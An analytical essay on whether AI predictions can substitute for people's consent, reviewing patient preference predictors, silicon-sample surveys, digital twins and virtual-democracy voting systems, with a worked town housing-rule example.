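Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) built the closest thing to a working predictor in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, using data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of ageing. They trained one model on demographic facts, another on information a hospital would probably have on file, and a third on richer information about individual preferences. Each model predicted whether a participant would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped, and all three predicted this more accurately than the participants' own partners. The highest accuracy was 70.6%, barely above the 68% that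 Shalowitz and colleagues found for surrogates, although the two figures come from different people answering different questions.

Tests of language models have been more artificial. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* used real cancer patients' answers to generate 50 synthetic patients, each of whom made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in expected survival, health limitations and cost. OpenAI's GPT-4 was given 28 of each patient's choices and predicted the other 20 with about 70% accuracy. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues note that earlier results of around 70% came from patients with similar preferences. It was therefore unclear whether a model could pick up the differences between individuals that are the reason for wanting a personalised tool.

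Sim and colleagues had 15 people train a proxy based on GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, and then consider five scenarios about resuscitation. These ranged from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life, with relatives arguing at the bedside. The participants agreed with the proxy on 86.7% of decisions. However, they had told the system their preferences during the exercise, so the result is weak evidence of how well a proxy would predict the choices of a patient who has left only old emails. Some participants wanted the proxy to help them think through their own wishes, while others could imagine it deciding for them, with a human approving the decision.

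GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models by late 2026 standards, and newer ones may do better, but that would be difficult to prove. Earp and colleagues suggest studying people shortly before they lose capacity and, where possible, after they recover. But illness can change people, so a patient who recovers may not give the answer she would have given before.

### The patient's own reasons

Philosophers objected to the PPP long before anyone built one. Stephen John argued that respecting a patient's autonomy requires more than correctly guessing her preferences. On a strong version of this view, a surrogate should consider only the reasons, values and evidence that the patient herself would have considered. S might well refuse artificial feeding, but presumably not because women of her age and education tend to refuse it.

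Earp and colleagues reply that critics hold machines to a higher standard than people. A surrogate might know from a recent conversation that Grandpa wants no treatment if he is in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery. Even if she has no idea why he wants this, nobody would accuse her of disrespecting him by passing it on. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the decision-maker must understand the patient's reasons. It is a weaker defense of the PPP, because the surrogate is reporting what Grandpa told her, whereas the PPP uses only facts such as his age and religion. The P4 would at least start from his own words.

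Earp and colleagues now think a predictor should look for the treatment that best fits the patient's deeper values, even if she would have chosen something else out of panic or weakness of will. Like Enoch, they would discount a refusal that came only from a fear of needles. The available tests do not measure whether a prediction fits those deeper values. Starke and colleagues, for instance, compared their models' output with people's stated preferences about resuscitation, whatever the reasons for them.

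Patients may also care how a prediction is made. The philosopher Mainz argues that someone might strongly object to an inference from her demographic group or social media posts. Earp and colleagues would make the tool voluntary and let people exclude sources they dislike. They add that only 21.8% of patients still give priority to involving their family once they learn how often surrogates do not know their preferences. Voluntary use is a sensible answer for people who think about the matter in time, but they are probably also the most likely to write an advance directive, and so the least likely to need a P4.

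### Unhelpful or unnecessary

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that the personalised tool fails no matter what the patient has left behind. Suppose Alice is unconscious after a car crash. Life support might save her, but she would be brain-damaged and completely paralysed. A month earlier, during a long discussion with a close friend, she wrote that she could think of nothing worse than such a life. If her family can read that message, they don't need a model trained on it. They are also better off with the original, because fine-tuning discards the date, the recipient and any sign of whether she was joking.

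If Alice never wrote anything relevant, the P4 will still produce an answer. Marchegiani expects it to use patterns from the model's general training, which makes it a kind of PPP that looks personal. The answer might be written in Alice's style, which could distress and mislead her family.

Marchegiani thinks mixed evidence is the most realistic case. Alice may have spent years telling her relatives that withdrawing life support is a sin, and only recently admitted to a friend that she was losing her faith. A fine-tuned model would tend to reproduce the view that occurs most often in the data, even if she no longer held it. Marchegiani instead proposes a search tool, the Patient Preference Retriever, that would find Alice's statements on both sides and quote them, with dates and sources, for her family and doctors to weigh.

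Earp and colleagues' 2026 paper appeared a month before Marchegiani's, but it contains a partial answer. A P4 could include reasons with its prediction, such as an email in which the patient said he would never want to live without being able to communicate, and people could then assess those reasons. But language models sometimes make things up, so the family would want to see the email itself, which is an argument for the retriever.

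A better defence of the P4 is that the relevant evidence may be spread over hundreds of remarks about pain, independence, money and risk, which together could favour one choice even if no single remark settled the matter. The retriever would leave surrogates to combine these remarks, and surrogates wrongly predict patients' choices about a third of the time. Nobody yet knows whether a P4 would do better. If it did, a hospital could show families its estimate beside the patient's own statements. Finding those statements would intrude on the patient's privacy, as Marchegiani acknowledges, since a search of her messages for her views on life support might also reveal an affair.

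### Recording a choice instead

Funer and Hempeler accept that predictors could help when a patient has left no guidance, but they would put more effort into making such cases rarer. Digital tools could help people think through their wishes and write them down. An advance directive is better evidence than a prediction because it records a preference the patient actually formed. Funer and Hempeler also quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who call advance directives "performative, not merely evidentiary". By signing one, a patient exercises her power to decide, much as she would by signing a consent form.

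Earp and colleagues do not dispute that directives take priority, but they reply that decades of campaigns to promote advance planning have had limited success. They also cite a review that found no evidence that advance planning influenced end-of-life decisions or made patients more likely to receive care in line with their goals. This weakens the case for relying on directives alone, but it does not give a prediction the authority of a directive or show that predictions would have more effect on hospital care.

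The two approaches can work together. Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion from other bioethicists that a P4 could draft a person's advance directive while she still has capacity. She would correct any mistakes and approve the draft, perhaps after talking to her family, making it her own instruction rather than a machine's estimate.

### Patients with no earlier self to consult

Substituted judgment relies on the patient's past. The patient spent years forming values and had a stake in what would happen to her if she lost capacity, so it is plausible that her earlier wishes should govern her treatment now. This reasoning does not apply to a young child, who has no such past.

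Wilkinson and colleagues discuss Hannah, a 12-year-old whose story they base on a real British case. Treatment for leukaemia has damaged her heart. Doctors expect her to die within months without a transplant, but she refuses one and wants to go home. The real girl, Hannah Jones, later changed her mind and had the transplant, and at 18 she said she was glad. A paediatric version of the P4, which does not yet exist, might have predicted this. Wilkinson and colleagues ask what such a prediction would have been worth.

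They doubt that the adult Hannah could have any authority over the child. That adult does not exist yet, and might never exist if the child's refusal stands. Her opinion may also depend on the decision, because some choices lead people to want what they chose and others lead them to regret it. Being allowed to refuse may have made it easier for Hannah to change her mind, whereas a forced operation might have hardened her opposition. The evidence is also skewed, because only children who survive can later say whether they regret what happened.

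Accuracy is also harder to judge for children. A predictor for adults can be compared with surrogates, who are trying to guess the same thing. The usual alternative for children is a judgment about what would be best for them, and an 80% success rate at predicting their later wishes does not show that a machine would make that judgment better. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore give predicted preferences a supporting role in working out a child's best interests. They see the most promise for adolescents who do not yet have full capacity but will probably gain it.

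### Which conditions hold for a public

The town council can ask most of the people its housing rule affects what they want, whereas S's doctors cannot ask her because she is in a coma. A vote costs money and many people may ignore it, but the council can still hold one. Some of those affected cannot be asked, such as infants and people who have not yet moved to the town. For them, officials have to rely on a mixture of prediction and judgment about their interests.

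Even the residents who can answer are more like Hannah than S in one way, since most have no settled view of the appeals deadline that a model could infer. Living under the rule might also change what they think of it. If they came to accept the deadline after a few years, that would be poor evidence that they would have agreed to it at the start.

Delay also has different consequences in a hospital. If a patient's heart stops, waiting while the family looks for more evidence amounts to deciding against resuscitation. Continuing to feed S is also a decision, and she cannot take part in it however long her family waits. A council that postpones its housing rule can usually keep the old procedure for a few months, which may be hard on applicants stuck in a slow queue but leaves time for a vote. In a flood, the council might have only hours to order an evacuation, and a forecast of how residents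 would respond could be valuable. The council's power to give the order would still have to come from somewhere else, such as an emergency law.

The decision about feeding also concerns S as it concerns nobody else. Her relatives will live with the result, but it is her body and her life, and an accurate prediction serves the person it describes. The council's forecast, by contrast, could be right about every resident and still show that they disagree, and the counterfactual question gives no rule for settling the disagreement.

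Lastly, once a patient can decide for herself, her decision overrides any prediction. Wilkinson and colleagues describe the standard view that adults with capacity have a "right to be wrong", so doctors must respect a patient's refusal of treatment even if they know for certain that she will regret it. If S recovered her capacity and refused further feeding, doctors would have to respect her refusal even if a P4 had predicted that she would accept it. The council could give residents a similar power by letting them reject the housing rule in a binding vote.

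## Survey answers from simulated people

The council's forecast of 64% is an example of silicon sampling, in which a model answers a survey as many different personas, replacing human respondents. The method is cheap, and a model can answer for a thousand imaginary residents in the time an interviewer might need to reach one real resident by phone. Researchers have tested its accuracy repeatedly since 2023. The totals can come within a few points of a real poll on familiar questions, but they are less reliable on new ones, and answers for small groups and individuals are even less reliable.

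### How a silicon sample works

Researchers first create the personas. Some copy the profiles of real people from an existing survey. Others draw characteristics at random, in proportion to how common they are in the population, which requires no individual records. For *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, published in November 2026, the American survey company Verasight started with a table of 21 million cells, each representing people who share one combination of characteristics. It adjusted the table to match the 2024 election result and the Pew Research Center's 2026 benchmarks for party identification, then drew 1,000 personas for each state.

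A researcher can then get each persona's answer by giving the model the persona, the question and the options "accept" and "reject", and reading off the probability of each word. For the retired bus driver, the model might give 58% to "accept" and 42% to "reject". Keeping both numbers matters because if every persona had a 58% probability of "accept" and the researcher recorded only the likelier answer, the silicon sample would show 100% support.

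The researcher then weights the answers to the population. Suppose homeowners make up 60% of the town and tenants 40%, and the model's average probability of acceptance is 70% for homeowners and 55% for tenants. The council's forecast is then 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 55 = 64%. Weighting corrects the mix of people but not errors in their simulated answers. If the homeowner estimate is right but only 30% of real tenants would accept the rule, the true figure is 54%, even though the sample contains the right share of tenants. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) makes this point about samples that match a population by sex, age and region.

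Errors for different groups can also cancel out in the total. If 80% of homeowners and 40% of tenants would accept the rule, the true total is again 64%. The forecast is then right for the town but 15 points too high for tenants, who are the most likely to apply for subsidised housing.

Only a comparison with human answers can reveal such errors. Researchers may compare totals, groups, individuals or the spread of opinion, and a silicon sample can do well on one and badly on another. They also need to compare the language model with simpler methods, because it adds little if a formula with a few demographic facts predicts the same answers as well. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compares four models with simpler statistical methods fitted to human data.

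### The first studies

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "silicon sampling" in *Out of One, Many*. They gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, short descriptions of individual participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. GPT-3 predicted how each person had voted in the presidential elections from 2012 to 2020. According to Verasight, the predictions matched people's reported choices 90% of the time. This was striking for 2023, but the descriptions included party identification, and most Americans who identify with a party vote for its candidate. Two of the three elections also took place before OpenAI trained GPT-3, so the training text could have covered how different groups had voted.

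*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) covered a much wider range of subjects, using about 1,500 questions from Pew's surveys to compare several models' answers with those of 60 American demographic groups. The gap between the models' opinions and the general public's was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. The models matched some groups especially poorly, such as people over 65 and widowed people. Naming a group in the prompt narrowed the gap somewhat but did not close it.

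In a third study, *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT take on the personas of election-survey respondents and rate how warmly they felt towards various social and political groups. The average ratings were close to the human averages, but they varied much less from person to person. The relationships between people's characteristics and their ratings also often differed from those in the human data. When the researchers reran the same prompt over three months, the results changed, presumably because OpenAI had updated the model. A change between repeated surveys of real people, by contrast, may reflect a change in public opinion.

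All three teams used models that are now several generations old, so the natural reply is that a model from 2026 would do better.

### A forecast of 14 Senate races

A test on past elections cannot show whether a model predicted the results or remembered them. Morris, Leff and Enns, who wrote the Verasight report, therefore finalized their forecasts of 14 competitive US Senate races five weeks before the elections of November 2026. They took the voting probabilities from GPT-6-sol, a recent OpenAI model, and later compared the forecasts with preliminary returns and with polling averages from the day they finalized the forecasts.

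| | Silicon samples | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error in the two-party margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared error across races, so large misses count more. Part of each method's error is a lean in the same direction across all the races. Subtracting the square of that lean from the squared error, then taking the square root, leaves about 6 points of error for the silicon samples and about 5 for the polls. Most of the difference between the two methods therefore comes from the silicon samples' stronger Republican lean. The polls also leaned Republican, but less, and *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) found that pre-election polls in general understated the Democrats'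 advantage.

Morris and his co-authors answer the question in their title with "No", but the result is closer than that suggests. One extra winner out of 14 could easily be luck, and the silicon samples required no interviews with voters in these states. But the pipeline used the last election's results and Pew's human surveys to set up its personas, so the forecast still depended on data from people. Elections are also an easy subject for a model, as the researchers note, because party loyalty explains so much of how people vote, whereas the town's housing rule has no party label.

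In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, a Pew Research Center study, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested whether digital twins could duplicate the results of high-quality opinion polls. The synthetic surveys estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), the same team found that synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

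Verasight and Pew both run human surveys, and Verasight sells them. Pew has also publicly committed to using human respondents. In *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*, Deane (2026) promises, "Real people, not machines, answer our surveys." These interests are a reason to examine the tests closely. In Verasight's favour, it fixed its forecasts before anyone knew the results, and its figures are fairly favourable to simulated respondents.

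A larger sample of simulated people would probably not have helped. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns describe four experiments that copied popular industry methods. Going from 500 simulated people to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 points to 6.7. In a random sample of real people, the same increase would cut the typical sampling error on an evenly split question from about 2.2 points to 0.7. Sampling error shrinks because chance differences between respondents average out, but simulated people based on the same model share its mistakes, so adding more of them does not remove those mistakes. Using newer models, combining models and adding live news did not help either, and some of these changes made the answers worse.

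### The best results for silicon samples

One of the most favourable comparisons comes from a team led by Michael Muthukrishna of the London School of Economics and Ben Warner. Research Live's *Synthetic surveys comparable to traditional research, finds study* discloses that Warner also works for Electric Twin, the company whose synthetic audience the team tested. The team ran one survey on several commercial panels of human respondents, with the same recruitment targets and weighting, and removed bots, duplicate accounts and people who failed attention checks. According to CMOtech UK, Electric Twin's answers fell within the range of the human panels' results on most questions.

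The human panels differed by as much as 20 points on voting intention, so a synthetic audience could fall within their range and still be far from the truth. Critics of silicon sampling tend to compare it with the best human surveys, but many organisations buy cheap online panels that disagree with one another. A council that chooses a silicon sample over such a panel may lose less accuracy than it expects, but it will no longer have answers that came from people.

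Simulated answers have also done well in market research. PyMC Labs and the consumer-goods company Colgate-Palmolive tested them against 57 surveys in which people had given 9,300 ratings of their willingness to buy proposed personal-care products. Models do poorly when asked to pick a number on a rating scale because they tend to choose the same safe number repeatedly. The researchers therefore had the model write a short reaction to each product and used a second program to convert the text into a spread of ratings. *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the method reached roughly 90% of human reliability.

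The 90% figure measures how closely the synthetic ratings tracked the human ones, relative to how closely one set of human ratings tracks another. It is not the share of purchases the model predicted correctly. Popular AI adds that the human ratings were answers to hypothetical questions, and people do not always buy what they say they would. Still, a tool that can rank toothpastes might also rank drafts of a housing rule. The council could compare a fourteen-day deadline with a thirty-day one, then take the more promising version to a public meeting to check the model's prediction.

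Independent researchers Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) call the performance of off-the-shelf models "impressive" given their ease of use and compared with other sources of synthetic data, though they do not think the models are close to disrupting research on public opinion. In the Verasight experiments, the THESEUS system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 points on the generic ballot, the standard question about which party people want to support for Congress. Many human polls differ from one another by that much.

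### Too little disagreement

A sample can have the right average but leave out most of the disagreement. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) measured this with 1,991 adults from Chile, 843 from France and 434 from Brazil. Each person had repeatedly chosen between two policy proposals. The researchers then gave language models each person's profile and the same pairs of proposals.

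The researchers used the choices to draw a two-dimensional map of people and proposals, with people who had similar preferences placed close together. The human participants spread out across the map, while their simulated counterparts bunched together. In the main comparisons, the variance of the simulated participants' positions was 0.4% to 10.5% of the human variance. Variance is a squared quantity, so the simulated people were typically 6% to 32% as far from the centre as the real ones. They refitted the map many times from different starting points, and the simulated spread was smaller than the human one in all 270 comparisons.

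Developers can make a model's answers more random by raising a setting called temperature, but this does not solve the problem, because people's differences are not random. A resident who objects to automated decisions will probably object to several related proposals, and random variation does not reproduce that pattern. Simulated answers can also be too consistent with one another and cover too narrow a range, as they did in *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a test of models as survey respondents.

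Fuentes-Jofre and Candia used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to keep the exact versions fixed. These models are smaller than the leading commercial systems, so the precise percentages may not carry over, but the general pattern has appeared in a larger model. In the Senate test, GPT-6-sol got the direction of most divides between groups of voters right but made the divides too small. The correlation between its group estimates and a human poll's was 0.79.

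Pew's team found the reverse, that the divides between groups were too large. Both findings can be right. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models with ten large surveys from the United States and Canada and found that the models shrink group differences on some topics and inflate them on others. The models seldom identified which groups differ most. A model can also exaggerate the gap between groups while removing most of the disagreement within them, for example by giving nearly all tenants one opinion and nearly all homeowners another.

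Researchers do not yet agree on which differences between people show up in simulated answers. In *Necessary for What?* (2026), models preserved differences in people's circumstances but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes, most sharply for religion and ethnic origin. Ratto found that on some questions models erased differences in circumstances, such as access to services. The two studies used different questions, which may explain the conflict. The council cannot apply a standard correction, because the direction of the error changes with the topic.

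In Ratto's most damaging result, the models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than a rule that gives every group the survey's average answer. For example, suppose 65% of homeowners and 55% of tenants would accept the housing rule, and the overall figure is 60%. A model that predicts 75% and 45% correctly identifies the more favourable group, but it is 10 points out for each, while the average is only 5 points out. The comparison is a little unfair, since nobody knows the average before running the survey. But it does show that a breakdown by age, income and ethnicity may be less informative than the overall figure above it.

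### A correct total and the wrong people

An exact total is little evidence that a model can predict any particular person's answer. Suppose 600 of a town's 1,000 residents would say yes to a proposal and 400 would say no. A program with no information about individual residents picks 600 at random and marks them as yes, and marks the rest as no. Its total of 60% is exactly right, but on average it correctly marks only 360 of the supporters and 160 of the opponents, which is 520 people, or 52%.

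The other 480 are 240 supporters marked as opponents and 240 opponents marked as supporters. These errors cancel out in the total, which is fine for a pollster, but anyone who treats the program's output as consent has recorded agreement from 240 people who would have refused. A program that marked everyone as a supporter would match more individuals, 60%, but overstate total support by 40 points. When a program correctly predicts the 60% total, it can match anywhere from 20% to 100% of individuals.

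Predicting individuals well takes more information about them. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. They gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer questions from the General Social Survey, a major American survey of social attitudes, as that person would. The participants also took the survey themselves, twice, two weeks apart.

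The study's famous 85% figure is a ratio. The twins matched people's original answers about 69% of the time, the people matched their own original answers about 81% of the time when they retook the survey, and 69 divided by 81 is 0.85. The interviews clearly helped, since twins given only demographic facts scored about 71% by the same ratio.

Dividing a model's accuracy by people's own consistency is sensible for a researcher who wants to know how much of the predictable part of a person the model has captured, but it is less suitable for consent. A woman who answers differently after two weeks has changed her mind or was never sure, and the new answer is still hers, whereas a different answer from her simulated twin is an error. The undivided accuracy is therefore the figure that matters to her, and by that measure the twin's answer differed from hers about three times in ten.

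A second project, Twin-2K-500, built digital twins of more than 2,000 people from their answers to over 500 questions. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that these twins matched 72% of the answers that the developers had held back for testing, or 88% after dividing by how consistently people repeated their own answers. The paper also describes a harder test of the approach, using 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms. The average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was only about 0.2, and the twins did only modestly better than a model given no personal information.

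A match rate of 72% and a correlation of 0.2 can describe equally good twins because they measure different things. A twin can match most answers just by giving the most common one, whereas correlation measures whether twins pick out the people who differ. At 0.2, a twin's answer accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. The researchers listed five ways in which twins distort their originals, including stereotyping, too little individuality and too much rationality. Failing to pick out dissenters is the serious problem for consent, because theirs are the answers a twin most needs to get right.

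In the Chilean data, the models chose the same proposal as the person they were simulating between 51% and 57% of the time across the main set of conditions, compared with 50% for random guessing. On a smaller set of held-back choices, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia also tested a rule that ignores the person and picks whichever proposal is more popular with other people. It was right 68% of the time, compared with 53% to 61% for the models on the same choices. Adding demographic facts about each person to the rule raised its score by less than one percentage point.

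Like the survey average in Ratto's study, the popularity rule depends on real people having made the same choices. The best individual result came from a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, which researchers trained on a large 2020 American election survey and then adjusted to a second survey. It predicted the answers of people in the second survey it had not been trained on, and of people in a 2022 survey, with up to 93% accuracy. It outperformed language models, above all on sensitive subjects such as racial resentment. However, political questions are easier to predict than most, and the network needed thousands of human answers to similar questions, which the council does not have for a fourteen-day appeals deadline.

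### The errors that matter most for consent

An error that barely changes a forecast's total can be decisive when someone uses the forecast as permission, most clearly when the error concerns a small group. If a model is off by 30 points for a group that makes up 3% of a town, the total moves by less than one point. FlowingData reports that in Verasight's first tests, the average error for the main demographic groups was about 8 points, but individual errors reached 15 points for Black respondents' disapproval of President Trump and 30 points for one of the smaller groups.

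Kennedy and colleagues found that the models were substantially worse for people with less common combinations of traits, such as Black Republicans, although some people had hoped that silicon samples would be most useful for groups that pollsters struggle to reach. Ratto likewise found lower accuracy for racial and ethnic minorities and for people with less education, lower incomes or no work. These people are also more likely to need subsidised housing. On a theory such as Scanlon's, which gives weight to the strongest individual objection, the council most needs to hear from the residents whom the model represents worst.

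A simulated survey can miss rare objections and the people who hold them. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* looked at questions that let people choose several options, and flagged options that more than 5% of human respondents but fewer than 1% of synthetic respondents chose. If the council asked residents what worried them about the rule, "I might be in hospital when the letter comes" could well be such an answer.

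In the Senate forecast, the silicon samples made their largest errors among young voters, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. Counting people who stay at home could make a simulated public more inclusive than a referendum if the model predicted their views accurately. At present, it would fill in non-voters' views with some of its least reliable guesses, and they could not be said to have chosen to be represented this way.

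THESEUS was off by about 2 points on presidential approval and by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Pollsters constantly publish new figures on presidential approval, and those figures end up in the text on which developers train models. So the method is least accurate on questions that people haven't already been asked, which are the ones a council would most like to answer without asking them. *Necessary for What?* recommends testing models on questions that a survey organisation has already put to the public, but good results there do not guarantee good results on a local rule that nobody has heard of.

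Simulations may also come to depend more on human surveys. *Plausible but Not Valid* warns that if people publish synthetic answers as equivalent to human ones, developers may train later models on them. Errors in the synthetic answers would then be hard to detect, because the human data needed to expose them would also contain answers from models.

Many residents would have no answer. In Verasight's first tests, the models almost never produced "don't know", although about 3% of people chose it. Those questions concerned President Trump and the parties, about whom most Americans have an opinion, so the share could be far higher for the appeals deadline. A resident who says "don't know" has neither accepted nor rejected the rule. If the model records her as a probable yes, the council counts support she never gave. This might be harmless if she would have supported the rule after thinking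 about it, but then the 64% would be a forecast of considered opinion, and the council presented it as current opinion.

Last, the result can depend on details of the prompt that no resident would see. Kennedy and colleagues found that changing only the order of the information about respondents could move the overall estimate by ten points or more. In the three-country study, swapping the positions of the two proposals changed between 12% and 31% of the models' choices. In the same study, adding the labels "extreme left" and "extreme right" to the ends of a numbered political scale in the prompt changed between 20% and 28% of one model's choices, but raised its agreement with the real people by only 3 to 4 points on average. In Chile, the model's left-right divide on the proposals ran opposite to the human one until the researchers added the labels.

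Human respondents also react to the wording and order of questions, and pollsters have long known how to exploit this. But a resident who dislikes a slanted question can complain or refuse to answer, which a persona can't do. A council could try several reasonable prompts in private and publish only the one that gives 64%. It could guard against this by publishing its prompt in advance and reporting the results from every version it tried. If those results ran from 52% to 70%, residents could see how much the 64% depended on the council's choice of prompt.

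## Models that vote in a person's place

A model's prediction about a person can also count as that person's vote, which makes errors about individuals matter more than they do in a survey. Since 2017, researchers have built systems that use predictions this way for narrow decisions, such as which food pantry should get a donation, and for open-ended political questions. In some of these systems, people knowingly train or appoint the model that votes for them. The residents in the housing example did neither, so appointing a model might provide the permission that the council's forecast lacks.

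### Learning how a person would vote

Virtual democracy is a method for making decisions that come up too often or too suddenly to be put to a vote. It learns each person's preferences from sample choices, predicts how that person would rank new options, and combines the predicted rankings. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) applies it to a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and which must hit one group of people or another. The data came from Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors 13 such dilemmas per session and asked which outcome they preferred. About 1.3 million people had made more than 18 million choices on the site.

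The method describes each outcome by its features, such as the number of victims, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they were crossing legally. It then assigns each voter a weight for every feature. In an example from *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023), two people both have a negative weight on the number of lives lost, but one has a positive weight on sacrificing pedestrians and the other, who would rather sacrifice passengers, has a negative one.

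The model scores an outcome for a voter by multiplying each of the outcome's features by the voter's weight for that feature and adding the results. If outcome *x* scores *s* points more than outcome *z*, the model predicts that the voter will choose *x* with probability Φ(*s*), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. The probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 84% when *x* is one point ahead. A program finds the weights that make the voter's recorded choices most probable, and can then use them to rank outcomes the voter has never seen.

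A car can't run 1.3 million models in time in an emergency, so Noothigattu and colleagues averaged everyone's weights into a single summary model. People whose choices are more consistent get larger weights, so averaging gives them more influence. Suppose two voters have a weight of +1 on some feature and a third has −3. The average is about −0.33, so the third voter prevails, although the other two would win a majority vote. In practice, the summary model still picked the same winner as a vote among the individual models in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten.

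These percentages compare models with other models. Nobody knew how the 1.3 million people would have voted on a new dilemma, so the researchers could not check the system against a real verdict. In simulated elections, where the researchers knew the voters' true preferences, models trained on 30 choices per voter found the right winner 84.3% of the time, and those trained on 100 found it 92.4% of the time. The Moral Machine data contained only about 14 choices per person.

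Moral Machine was built to study how people judge these dilemmas, and Noothigattu and colleagues later realised that the same data could be used to automate decisions. But a visitor who clicked through 13 dilemmas was answering a questionnaire, not voting on how cars should behave, let alone appointing a model to vote for her.

### Food donations in Pittsburgh

In a later project, the voters knew what they were building. Volunteers for 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Its dispatchers each handled more than 100 donations on a busy day and often chose whichever recipient was convenient, so 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations for a year to build 23 models that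 would vote on where each donation should go.

The participants chose between pairs of imaginary recipients that differed in travel time, local poverty, weeks since the last donation and other features. Many also wrote an explicit rule that gave points for each feature. The researchers then showed participants two models, one learned from their choices and one based on their rule, without saying which was which. They went through the cases where the models disagreed and asked which represented the participant better. Of the 15 people who reached this step, ten chose the model learned from their choices and five chose their own rule.

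On 50 new comparisons, the learned models matched people's answers 83% of the time on average, and the written rules matched 78%. One volunteer's learned model matched only 56%. The director of a shelter and food pantry picked his written rule, which matched 76% of his answers, over a learned model that matched 90%. He thought policy should come from principles, and he trusted the rule he had worked out more than his own case-by-case choices. Where the two differed, he was prepared to treat his choices as mistakes. Like an advance directive, his rule records a decision instead of predicting one.

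One of the charity's employees had the opposite reaction. Her written rule favoured poor neighbourhoods, but her choices between pairs favoured short drives because the pairs reminded her of daily operations. She picked the model learned from those choices as the more realistic one. It is hard to say which model was accurate before she decided.

Participants generally trusted the combined system and thought it fair, and almost all were glad that a human dispatcher would make the final decision from a list of recommendations. One volunteer became more wary of the charity after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food. She also wondered whether other people had put as much effort into their models as she had. That worry is reasonable for any larger version, because these participants spent hours with the researchers, who paid them $10 an hour. People who spend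 five minutes training a model may get a worse one and have less reason to trust it.

The participants also chose how much each group's votes should count, giving the staff 46% on average, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Lee and colleagues then ran the system on 1,760 past donations. It spread the food more evenly than the dispatchers had, reducing the Gini index, which measures inequality from 0 to 100, from 68 to 42. It also sent more food to poorer areas and shortened the median trip from 6.15 miles to 5.5.

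### Voting rules and prediction errors

Models sometimes get people's rankings wrong, and these errors can change the result of a vote. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (2019), Kahng, Lee and colleagues looked for voting rules that are likely to give the same result on predicted rankings as on true ones.

One candidate is the Borda count. With three options, each voter's favourite gets two points, the next gets one and the last gets none, and the option with the most points wins. Pairwise-majority rules compare the options two at a time. A beats B if more voters prefer A to B than B to A. When these results fit into a single order with no ties or cycles, every pairwise-majority rule returns that order. The rules differ only in how they handle other cases, such as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

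Suppose 100 residents rank three versions of the housing rule: a fourteen-day deadline for appeals, a thirty-day deadline, and a requirement that an official check every rejection. Fifty-five residents want quick decisions and rank the versions in that order. The other 45 put thirty days first, the official check second and fourteen days last. A model predicts 80 of the 100 rankings correctly. In the rest, it swaps the top two options for 11 of the 55 and the bottom two for 9 of the 45.

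| | True rankings | Predicted rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Voters ranking 14 days, 30 days, check | 55 | 44 |
| Voters ranking 30 days, 14 days, check | 0 | 20 |
| Voters ranking 30 days, check, 14 days | 45 | 36 |
| Voters who prefer 14 days to 30 days | 55 | 44 |
| Borda points for 14 days | 110 | 108 |
| Borda points for 30 days | 145 | 156 |
| Borda points for the check | 45 | 36 |

Under a pairwise-majority rule, fourteen days wins on the true rankings, but thirty days wins on the predicted ones. Under the Borda count, thirty days wins on both. The prediction errors all favour thirty days over fourteen because the larger group ranks fourteen just above thirty, so a small mistake reverses them. The smaller group ranks them at opposite ends, so swapping two adjacent options can't reverse their order.

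Kahng and colleagues prove general results of this kind. They assume that each pair of options a predicted ranking puts in the wrong order multiplies that prediction's probability by a fixed factor, φ, between 0 and 1. Under the Borda count, if one option leads another by a moderate margin in average points, the chance that errors will reverse them shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. For pairwise-majority rules, they construct electorates in which errors will probably reverse two options even though every comparison has a clear majority, and adding voters doesn't help. In simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, the Borda count made no mistakes when φ was 0.3 or less. At higher values of φ, where predictions are noisier, it made fewer mistakes as the gap in points widened.

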